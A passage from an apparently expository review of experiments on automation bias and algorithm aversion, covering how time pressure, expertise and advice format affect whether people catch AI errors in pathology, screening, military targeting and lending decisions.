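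Other experiments found little automation bias or none. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), AI generally improved pathologists' performance, and wrong advice overturned a correct first assessment in only about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even when the suggestions were correct. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias, both at the US Military Academy and among the general public. Three of the studies reviewed by Romeo and Conti, one of them with 124 police officers, found that people mainly followed advice that agreed with what they already believed.

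The results differ partly because researchers measure automation bias in different ways. Romeo and Conti found that the most common measure is agreement with a wrong recommendation, which includes people who would have made the same mistake unaided. A stricter measure, which *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) calls over-reliance, counts only people who start with the right answer, see wrong advice and change their minds. The pathologists' 7% is based on this stricter measure, so it is not directly comparable with the radiologists' 80%.

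The strict measure is also flawed, because it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the system's, which changes how they use the advice. When Agudo and colleagues asked people to judge a defendant's guilt, those who saw the AI's assessment first were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. A drone operator usually sees the label along with the picture, before making a judgement, so the pathologists' 7% may be too low for that job. The finding that people cling to their own judgement may be more relevant to a loan officer who reads the file before looking at the score.

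### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis that pools 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, but did worse by 0.23 than whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI.

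The average combines gains and losses. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by an average of 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by an average of 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a supervisor would.

One of the pooled studies tested two tasks with the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both. People classified 81% of bird images correctly on their own and 90% with the AI. To reduce the AI's 27 errors per 100 images to ten, they must have corrected at least 17 of them, or 63%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, so per 100 reviews they spoiled about four more of the AI's answers than they fixed. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task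 are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If that is right, improving the software can cause the same person's overrides to reduce accuracy instead of raising it.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier work for generative AI. They used AI agents to find and code 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.35. The confidence intervals for the old and new shortfalls overlap, so the figures don't establish that the shortfall has grown, but there is no sign that it has disappeared with newer AI.

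The update did revise one finding. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people working alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Dividing the work so that the person and the AI handle different parts was also associated with better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both as hypotheses because the experiments differed in many other ways. The update also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so the 2024 analysis remains the better guide to a conventional credit score.

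Neither analysis separates the catch rate from the false override rate or addresses which errors matter most, so the shortfall doesn't show how much of the problem is automation bias.

### Planted errors and real ones

Experimenters plant errors at rates that few organisations would tolerate. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events. In an ECG experiment by Bond and colleagues, which Romeo and Conti describe, half of the single automated diagnoses shown to the 30 physicians were wrong. High error rates keep the number of cases manageable. Estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 100 wrong outputs. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 cases, participants would have to review about 100,000 cases to encounter that many.

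Frequent errors probably make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, which raises the catch rate. Other laboratory conditions lower it. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited crowdsourcing workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have good reason to accept the machine's answer and move on. All four studies that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and studies that found bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. A catch rate from the laboratory may therefore be too high or too low for a bank or a drone unit, and the difference between two groups in the same experiment is more informative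 than either group's score.

Real stakes are hard to reproduce in a laboratory, and no participant in these studies could kill anyone. Rahwan's second function for the human, accountability, assumes that people take more care when they will bear the consequences. Kupfer and colleagues tested a mild version of this with 93 people choosing job candidates, and found that stressing their responsibility made no significant difference to how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations. The study was small and no real hire was at risk, so it is weak evidence about an officer who could face a court martial.

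Most experiments also end before participants gain much experience with the system. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), 386 participants had four opening trials to learn how reliable a human or GPT-5 adviser was. The adviser argued for the right answer in either all four trials or half of them. That is enough for a first impression, but a loan officer may review thousands of files the system classified correctly before reaching the first error. If carelessness takes that long to develop, an hour-long experiment will miss it.

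## Experiments on time pressure

Experimenters can use a countdown to study haste in an hour-long laboratory session, though an hour may be too short for carelessness to build up. Haste can affect a supervisor in three ways. A loan officer may have no time to open the passport that would expose a wrong birth year. A drone operator may recognise that the target is a farmer but not reach the abort button before the weapon hits. Either of them may also have time to check and act, but decide to trust the system and move on. Most experiments mix these effects, although the effects call for different remedies. For example, putting the passport on the first screen helps an officer who has no time to open it, but not one who has decided to trust the system.

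### Too little time to look

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) limited only how long participants could look at the faces. The 129 participants saw pairs of unfamiliar faces for two, five or ten seconds and had to say whether both pictures showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer, saw the answer from a simulated face recognition system, and gave a final answer. They knew that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

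Participants relied on the system more when they had less viewing time, changing their answer on 17.7% of trials after two seconds and on 14.8% after ten. Most of these changes were improvements, and average accuracy rose from 65% to 79%. But when the system was wrong, participants abandoned about 44% of their correct first answers after two seconds of viewing, 45% after five and 31% after ten. This suggests that people catch fewer of the system's errors when they have less time, but the differences were not statistically significant. The system made only two errors at each viewing time, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

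Participants relied too little on the system, which would have done better alone at every viewing time. When the system contradicted a participant's wrong first answer, the participant switched only about half the time. Based on the published counts, participants overrode about 27% of the system's errors but also about 17% of its correct verdicts.

Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, tracked how 45 novices searched X-rays of bags for guns and knives. Participants uncovered each picture piece by piece with a mouse, and had either five or ten seconds per bag. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether there was a threat. Participants with five seconds uncovered less of the harmless bags before giving up, and their overall accuracy was 84%, compared with 90% for those with ten. However, the five-second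 group did not depend on the aid more, and had little reason to, since participants on average did slightly better without it (88%) than with it (86%).

Extra information on the display also takes time to read. In an experiment that Tatasciore and Loft reported in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. They judged the advice less accurately with 12 seconds to decide than with 25. Showing more of the system's reasoning improved their accuracy but did not reduce the effect of the shorter time limit.

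### Too little time to act

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look before giving a first answer from the time they had to make a final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. The effect of looking time depended on the task. People ignored the AI more often when they had less time for the final decision.

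This result makes sense because participants had already committed to an answer and could reject the AI's suggestion by leaving that answer unchanged. Running out of time favours the default outcome. Here the default was the participant's own judgement, but for an operator on the loop it is the system's.

In the luggage experiment by Rieger and colleagues, the aid correctly flagged 29 of every 30 bags that held a weapon. Yet participants given five seconds passed about 15% of these bags, compared with about 6% for those given ten, and having the aid made little difference. Some of those misses were probably timeouts, because a bag counted as harmless if the participant didn't answer in time.

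In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to act as drone operators. Each scenario described the presence of enemies and the risks to civilians, allies and infrastructure. Participants had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without a recommendation from an AI. They attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60% of the moral dilemmas. Salatino and colleagues report that the type of scenario influenced attack rates, but do not report that the time limit or the AI's recommendation did.

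The attack rate could have stayed stable even if participants handled the advice better under one time limit than the other. If an AI wrongly recommends attacking as often as it wrongly recommends holding back, people can follow all of its errors without changing the total number of attacks. The scenario also gave participants facts that a real operator would have to infer from a picture, which is the hardest part of the operator's job.

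The shorter time limit and the AI each made participants feel slightly less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating fell from 73 to 71 under the shorter limit and from 75 to 69 with the AI. Rahwan hoped that accountability would give people a reason to limit mistakes. Judging by these ratings, time pressure may slightly weaken that motive.

### Choosing to rely on the aid

People who can overrun a deadline can choose how much to check. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) gave online participants logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The rules and symptoms were on the screen, so participants could check the AI's recommendation by working through them. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time.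 The best medicine earned a full point and the second-best half a point.

In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some of them with a timer that recommended 60 seconds per puzzle. When the time ran out, the timer turned red and went into negative numbers, but participants could carry on. Some worked without advice, some saw the advice along with the puzzle, and some had to answer before they saw it. (A fourth group got a mixture.)

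| | No advice | Advice first | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score without timer | 66% | 77% | 79% |
| Score with timer | 51% | 74% | 76% |
| Seconds per puzzle without timer | 86 | 76 | 79 |
| Seconds per puzzle with timer | 44 | 41 | 55 |
| Wrong or second-best advice followed, without timer | – | 41% | 36% |
| Wrong or second-best advice followed, with timer | – | 59% | 44% |

Among people who saw the advice first, the timer cut the catch rate from 59% to 41%, if second-best recommendations count as errors. Their score fell by only three points because they followed bad advice on only about seven more puzzles in 100, and some of that advice still earned half a point. An employer who watched only overall accuracy could easily miss the drop in the catch rate.

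These participants averaged 41 seconds per puzzle, well under the recommended 60, which suggests that many were saving time by choice rather than running out of it. That choice made some sense, because people without advice scored 15 points lower under the timer, so the AI helped more when time was short. But the timer also reduced how much people with advice improved on the AI, which would have scored 70% alone. Their lead over it shrank from seven points to four.

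Some people relied on the AI much more than others. Those who followed the most bad advice in the first ten minutes tended to do so in the next ten as well, and personality questionnaires predicted this only weakly. With the timer running, only the half who relied less on the AI outperformed the AI alone.

Having to answer first reduced the effect of time pressure but added 14 seconds per puzzle. *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2020) reports a similar result from two luggage-screening experiments with limits of 4.5 and nine seconds. The shorter limit worsened performance when the aid's advice came before people inspected the bag, but not when it came afterwards. In both experiments, people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone.

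Experts gave more weight to the AI under pressure too, though the change was modest. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, half of them under a ten-second countdown. They gave their own earlier estimate more weight than the AI's without the countdown, but weighted the two about equally with it. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct assessment in 19 of 280 cases under each condition. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it, but with so few cases the difference could easily be chance.

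More reliance can also improve results. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they complied more and did as well as the aid or better. Rieger and Manzey found no such benefit, even with a highly reliable aid. Rieger and colleagues suggest one reason is that the earlier experiments set much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. A bank that wants its staff to overrule good software less often can ask them to do so without putting them under time pressure.

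Reliance is most clearly deliberate when people have to ask for help. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had participants plan missile strikes by matching missiles to missions. Participants called on the automation significantly more often when time was short, but their overall strategies did not change significantly. The result is weak evidence of how often people catch the automation's errors, because people can ask for more help without accepting wrong answers.

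*Offloading Score* (2026) treats the link between haste and reliance as settled and uses it to validate a new measure of how much people rely on AI. In its experiment, 40 people build web applications with AI tools in either one hour or four, and the measure should be higher for those with one hour. The results from Cao and colleagues and from the luggage experiments cast doubt on this test, because a valid measure could still show no difference if haste does not increase reliance in this task.

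### Caseloads and quotas

Few jobs put a countdown on each case. *Stuck on Suggestions* points out that time pressure in pathology typically comes from the number of cases. Some organisations turn their caseload into a time limit for each case. Hua and colleagues, for example, cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger at passport control.

The best evidence that a heavy caseload can act like a deadline comes from an airport. *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* reports a four-month field study in which 22 security screeners inspected X-rays of cabin bags for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others worked in 20-minute sessions. The hit rate was steady at low and average caseloads, but when the caseload was high, the screeners worked faster and found fewer of the items they were looking for. They were trained staff doing their real job, but the study measured how well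 they searched, not whether they corrected a machine's errors.

A second task may have an effect similar to that of time pressure, since a loan officer who also answers the phone has fewer minutes for each file. None of these experiments varied a second task separately from the time allowed, so they cannot show how similar the two effects are.

A daily quota is more like the soft timer in the alien puzzles than the time limit on the vanishing faces. Suppose a loan officer has 400 minutes to finish 100 files, or four minutes each, and checking a passport takes two. The officer can spend ten minutes on one file by hurrying through others, and can look at the passport for longer than five seconds. A doubtful file can also usually wait until the next day, so the officer rarely runs out of time to act. But each passport check uses up half the time for another file. If the officer checks passports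 only for files that look odd, they will miss any wrong age that looks plausible.

The finding most likely to carry over is therefore that people working against a soft deadline follow more wrong advice even when they have time to check it. This habit may also persist after the time pressure ends. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they kept working in much the same way without it. An officer who learns to skim at the end of a busy month might likewise keep skimming in a quiet one, though a few minutes of puzzles are weak evidence for that.

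The size of the effect is harder to generalize to officers. In the puzzles, 40% of the recommendations were wrong or second-best, and an officer who rarely sees an error may skim more than the participants did. But a passport is much firmer evidence than a glimpse of two faces. When the face recognition system was wrong, Hua and colleagues' participants switched to its answer in 33% of cases where they had guessed, but in only 7% of cases where they were sure. An officer who has read the right birth year in a passport will probably correct the form even in a hurry, so the greater danger is that an officer with a quota won't open the passport at all.

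## Experiments on identifying military targets

People identifying military targets usually have to interpret an image, with no identity document to check. Experiments on this task have produced very different results. In some, participants changed their minds most of the time when a machine contradicted them. In others, trainee officers and soldiers were wary of a machine's advice or ignored it. The experiments differed considerably in their tasks and in what the researchers measured.

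### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest of these experiments, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries (Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States). Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary. A guide gave them three features to compare: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail.

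Participants first completed five practice rounds with no time limit and learned whether each answer was right. They then completed ten test rounds with a limit of ten or seven seconds. In the first five test rounds, they could see the features only partly. The last five were harder because one feature was completely hidden.

After giving a first answer, participants received a recommendation from a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, in about eight of every nine rounds. The team member was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" for the task or still being in training. Participants could then keep their answer or switch. In the remaining rounds they received no advice, and their first answer stood. The experimenters chose at random whether to make the advice right or wrong, so it was right only about half the time, however the team member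 was described.

Participants switched their answer after 23% of recommendations. The advice was random and contradicted their first answer about half the time, so they switched in at most 46% of those cases. The description of the adviser made little difference. Mentioning "extensive testing" raised the switching rate by less than two percentage points. Harder rounds raised it by about three. People switched most often for a tested human analyst, but if the adviser was still in training they preferred the AI.

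Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it. Their index of AI background combined a short quiz with questions about exposure to the subject and experience with AI or programming. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% among people with the least AI background, peaked at 25% among those with a middling amount, and fell to 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this to a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners know enough to feel confident about a technology but too little to see its limits.

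The curve shows how often people switched, not how often they relied on the AI too much, since someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. Horowitz and Kahn have some evidence that people with more AI background also switched more wisely. Among participants who did badly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error rather than created one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. But knowing about AI doesn't help anyone recognise a tail shape, so these people may have looked at the pictures more carefully. The sample also included few real experts, as only 25 of about 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

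### The same task at West Point

Horowitz and Kahn defended their use of the general public because they saw no reason to expect military staff to do this task differently. They later tested that assumption with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets, who did the task in May 2025, with 702 people from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

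In the practice rounds, the cadets identified aircraft correctly 77% of the time, compared with 52% for the public. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

To measure automation bias, the study used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because participants could check the answer against the guide in those rounds. Cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). Cadets rejected correct advice, which the study treats as algorithm aversion, in 44.4% of their trials, and the public did so in 45.1%.

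All four percentages are shares of all trials, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 3.9% and 9.0% understate how persuasive wrong advice was. In a statistical model restricted to trials with wrong advice, the predicted rate of switching was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the public (15.0% to 21.3%).

The figure of about 45% probably has a more serious problem, because the count behind it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four rounds out of nine, one would expect 524 trials with advice, very close to the 516 that the study counted. A cadet who gave the right answer, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

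By a rough calculation, cadets could have refused a genuine correction in only about 60 of the 229 trials that the study counts as rejections. The advice should have been right in about 258 of their trials, and if they did as well as in practice, their first answer was already right in about 200 of those. By the same reasoning, no more than about 380 of the public's 718 rejections were real refusals. These counts are weak support for the study's conclusion that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups.

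Practice scores also allow a rough estimate of the share of wrong recommendations each group caught. If 77% of the cadets' first answers were right and wrong advice then changed 8% of their answers from right to wrong, they would have caught about 69% of the wrong recommendations. For the public, the corresponding figures are 52% and 18%, which gives a catch rate of about 34%. About 25 points of that 35-point gap come from the cadets' better first answers and only about ten from their greater resistance to the AI. The true gap may be smaller, because the test rounds were harder than practice and the cadets' higher scores had more room to drop. Still, an army that wants its staff to catch more errors may gain more by teaching them to recognise aircraft than by teaching them about AI.

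On the same assumptions, the public abandoned a correct answer about a third of the time when wrong advice contradicted it, and the cadets did so about a tenth of the time. The public's rate is within the range Hua and colleagues found for face matching.

It isn't clear why the cadets were harder to mislead. They knew more about AI, and West Point teaches them to work with it, but in the statistical model neither AI background nor practice accuracy predicted who followed wrong advice. The public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT had made most people familiar with AI's mistakes. The cadets were all American, and they were the 45% of an introductory course who responded to an email offering a tiny amount of course credit. Any of these differences could have contributed, but 20 errors among the cadets are too few to separate their effects.

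The cadets switched nearly twice as often for an adviser described as tested as for one described as still in training, while comparable members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the description is accurate. In this experiment, however, both advisers were right half the time, so the cadets' habit did not protect them from a false assurance that the system had been tested.

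### A robot that disagreed at random

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments with 135 students and then 423 people online, in which participants were much easier to sway. At each of 12 destinations on a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, with no pause between them. A tick on a photograph meant that enemies were there, and a tilde meant civilians. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried and how sure they were.

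A robot then agreed with the participants half the time and disagreed the other half, regardless of the truth. Participants classified the target again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible, and had told participants that the decision was theirs. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right. To make the stakes vivid, Holbrook and colleagues had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike.

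When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their classification 58.3% of the time and the online participants 67.3%. When it agreed, nearly everyone kept their answer. The students' first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% when the robot disagreed. For the online group it fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot disagreed in only half the trials and did little harm in the others, so the loss over the whole mission was probably about half as large, roughly nine points for the students and twelve for the online group.

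The decision to fire followed the same pattern. After a disagreement, 61.9% of the students' decisions and 66.7% of the online group's went against their own first classification. However, people who had first identified civilians were less likely to change their minds than people who had first identified enemies. The robot therefore talked participants out of strikes more easily than into them, which is safer for Rahwan's civilian.

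Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and it was, because the robot was guessing, but participants had no way to know that. Suppose someone is 55% sure of an answer, which was about the average, and believes the robot is right 70% of the time. Once the robot disagrees, the chance that the person is right drops to about 34%, so switching is reasonable. The online participants did rate the robot as better at the task than themselves, at 3.8 against 2.9 on a five-point scale.

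Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people might have worked out from the robot's frequent disagreement that it was faulty. That would have been difficult in 12 trials. If their errors were unrelated, a participant who is right 70% of the time and a robot that is right 90% of the time would disagree about four times in 12, compared with six times for this robot.

### Why the robot was more persuasive

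The main figures, 23% for the aircraft and 58% or 67% for the robot, exaggerate the difference because the 23% is a share of all recommendations, while the 58% and 67% are shares of disagreements only. The last row of this table shows the results on a common basis.

| | Aircraft, public | Aircraft, cadets | Drone, students | Drone, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to see the evidence | 7 or 10 seconds | 7 or 10 seconds | 0.65 seconds | 0.65 seconds |
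| Guide to check against | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Right without advice | 53% (practice) | 77% (practice) | 72% | 65% |
| Switched when contradicted | At most 46% | At most 28% | 58% | 67% |

A substantial gap remains, and the obvious explanation is that the drone task left people unsure. Uncertainty clearly mattered within that task. Students who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had been 66% sure of it on average, while those who changed it had been 49% sure. Holbrook and colleagues had also used pilot tests to set the difficulty so that participants would be neither very certain nor completely lost. They needed a task in which people could be swayed, so the high reversal rates are partly a product of the design.

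But lack of skill can't be the whole explanation. The public did worse at recognising aircraft than either drone group did at remembering symbols, and had just learned from practice feedback that they were doing badly, yet they deferred less often. The evidence each group had may explain the difference better. People who compared a tail with a guide had a reason for their answer, even if the comparison was careless, while those who glimpsed a tick among eight photographs had only a memory, which they couldn't check.

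The form of the advice also differed. The aircraft adviser gave a one-line text verdict, although Defense One (2026) called it a chatbot. The screen then reminded participants of their own first answer. The robot talked participants through the task, agreed with them in a practice trial, and repeated its objection if they held firm. Its manner during the mission mattered only slightly. In the online experiment, people reversed their decisions 67.9% of the time with a humanoid robot that spoke and reacted, and 65.1% of the time with a machine that displayed its verdicts in a text box. Because that machine had also explained the task aloud at the start, we can't tell from the experiment how people would have treated a label alone.

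No one has varied exposure time, the guide, certainty and the form of advice one at a time in the same task, so we can only guess how much each contributes. A drone operator's position resembles both experiments in some ways. As in the aircraft task, the operator may have several seconds or more to look, but has no guide for telling farmers from fighters by the shape of their tools. If the man being watched walks behind a wall, the operator has to rely on memory and the system's label.

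### Labels on a gunsight

An Australian experiment comes closer to that position. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to act as gunners with a remote weapon. The trainees watched clips, each about 20 seconds long, in which actors played a stranger approaching friendly soldiers. The stranger carried a rifle or a camera in one series, and a gun or a phone in the other. To shoot, the trainees moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked.

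Some clips had boxes and labels in the style of commercial object recognition software, and the labels could be right or wrong. The orders allowed participants to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons, so a correct label of "rifle" was not enough to justify a shot.

The labels didn't detectably improve or worsen the decisions. Dobos and colleagues think participants trusted their own eyes enough to give the software no significant weight. This is a useful check on the aircraft results, because participants in those experiments had to commit themselves before they saw the advice, which may have made them stubborn. The trainee officers saw the label and the scene together, as a drone operator would, and still weren't misled.

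The experiment had 81 people watch 12 clips each, so it could have missed a modest effect. The full report, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), also limits the conclusion to fairly straightforward scenes in which people are sure of what they see. In such scenes, a supervisor is most likely to catch a wrong label, and the software is least useful.

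### Soldiers who approve strikes

The largest study of military personnel, *Black Box Warfare* (2026), examined a later step, the approval of a strike. It used a replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially in scenarios with high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

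The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. This difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky argues that legal and ethical scholars have too often assumed this bias without testing for it, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

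The result is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to a machine because it is a machine. It is weaker evidence that they would catch its mistakes, because it compares trust in two sources, and a person can trust both too much. For example, an officer who approved 90% of strikes proposed by analysts and 80% of those proposed by software (invented figures) would count as averse to the software, even if half of the software's proposals were wrong.

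The participants rejected the software's proposals more readily, which may spare some civilians, but a lower approval rate doesn't show that they could tell good proposals from bad ones. The finding about detailed information is therefore ambiguous. Details are useful if they help an officer recognise a sound proposal, but if they only make every proposal seem better founded, they would remove a hesitation that was protecting people.

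A machine can still influence people with military training on questions of values. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser in command exercises. They then faced a hypothetical war in which they had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians. About 48% of cadets changed their choice, with almost the same share for the robot (20 of 41) and the human (10 of 21).

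The adviser then recommended the opposite, and 28 of those 30 cadets changed again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer. The experiment had no group without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers because they were asked the same question repeatedly. The contrast with the Australian gunners is still plausible. A gunner can look at the object in the stranger's hand, but looking cannot settle how many soldiers a civilian's life is worth. An operator who can see that a house contains a family might still accept a system's judgement that the target justifies the strike.

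### Stakes and missing labels

None of these participants could kill anyone or be killed. Holbrook and colleagues worked hard to make people take the task seriously, and their participants' reluctance to reverse a civilian classification suggests that they partly succeeded. Real operators may also experience fear, fatigue, anger at an enemy and pressure from a commander, which could push them towards the machine's answer or away from it. An experimenter can't ethically reproduce most of these conditions.

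Almost all of this evidence also concerns commission errors. The West Point study could not measure omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only when they received advice. Holbrook and colleagues' robot always gave an opinion. The Australian clips without labels tested people with no software, rather than with software that labels some things in a scene and misses another. A cadet's skill at rejecting wrong advice about an aircraft is little guide to whether a drone operator would notice a child the software had left unmarked.

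## Experiments on loan decisions

Lenders can randomly assign applications to human reviewers and later see who repaid, so experiments can measure how much people's overrides help or hurt. The results vary widely. In one experiment, professionals' overrides eliminated nearly all the benefit of a good model. In another, staff who more often departed from a model had fewer late payments on their loans.

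### Professionals who ignored good advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) tested how 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany handled advice from an AI. Half of the participants in the study, which was done for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, worked in banking and half in human resources.

The loans came from a trust game. Earlier, 528 members of the public had each received a loan of 100 units (worth €4.30), which grew to 300 when invested. They could send any amount of this back to the lender, and on average they sent 108 units. Each banker made 12 choices, each between two of these borrowers, and earned what one of the chosen borrowers had sent back. The HR staff instead hired people for an arithmetic task.

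Participants saw six facts about each applicant: gender, age band, nationality, education, income and an interview score. A third of them chose without a model's help. Another third also saw grades from a "generic" model that used all six facts and graded men well above women and Germans somewhat above Italians. The rest saw grades from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

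Neither model improved the bankers' decisions. Without a model, they got back 109.1 units per loan, about the same as picking at random would have returned. They got back 109.8 with the generic model and 107.2 with the fair model. Following every recommendation would have returned 119.8 and 114.9, respectively. The HR staff also did worse than their models.

Participants barely used the advice. Even when a model graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the better-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They also don't seem to have been good at judging which advice to reject. If the average applicant returned 108 units and the generic model's choice returned 119.8, the other applicant in each pair returned about 96. Someone who followed the advice 55% of the time, regardless of whether it was right, would have got about 109 units, almost the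 same as the bankers. Participants saw six facts about each applicant, but their overrides were little better than those of the loan officer who sees only the word "refuse".

Ignoring the advice may do less harm outside the experiment. The researchers trained the models on the same 528 people whom the professionals later judged, and had no separate group to test them on. So the advice was probably more accurate than it would be for new applicants.

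The generic model's bias affected participants' decisions even though they were reluctant to follow its advice. If a model always favours the German in a mixed pair and people follow it 55% of the time, Germans are chosen in 55% of those pairs. To remove the bias, people would have to override the model more often when it favours a German, and these participants did not. Italian professionals showed bias against Italian applicants when they had the generic model, but not when they chose alone. The fair model left the German professionals' bias against Italians unchanged.

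Unaided participants favoured women over men. The fair model reduced that preference, and the generic model shifted choices towards men, enough to create a bias against women among male professionals. However, these results combine the two professions, and unaided bankers did not discriminate by gender or nationality, so the figures are a better guide to oversight in general than to lending.

A conference paper on the same experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, concludes that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This fits the repayments well but the discrimination results less well, because advice that participants mostly disregarded still changed whom they chose.

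The bankers also had a financial reason not to correct the generic model's bias, because following it would have earned them about five units more per loan than following the fair model. In later interviews, 13 participants tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who faces the same conflict.

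### Could people tell when the model was wrong?

In March 2019, Green and Chen asked 732 online workers in the United States to predict whether borrowers would default (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Each judged 40 real loans from the company Lending Club, about a quarter of which had ended in default. Participants saw the same seven facts about each loan that the model used, including the interest rate and the borrower's income and credit score.

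Participants gave the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points, and earned a bonus of up to $2 according to this score:

**score = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the borrower defaults and 0 if the borrower repays. A prediction of 30% therefore scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.757 |
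| People who saw the model's prediction | 0.802 |
| People who gave their own estimate, then saw the model's and could revise | 0.813 |
| People who saw the prediction and, after answering, the loan's outcome | 0.779 |
| Model alone | 0.823 |

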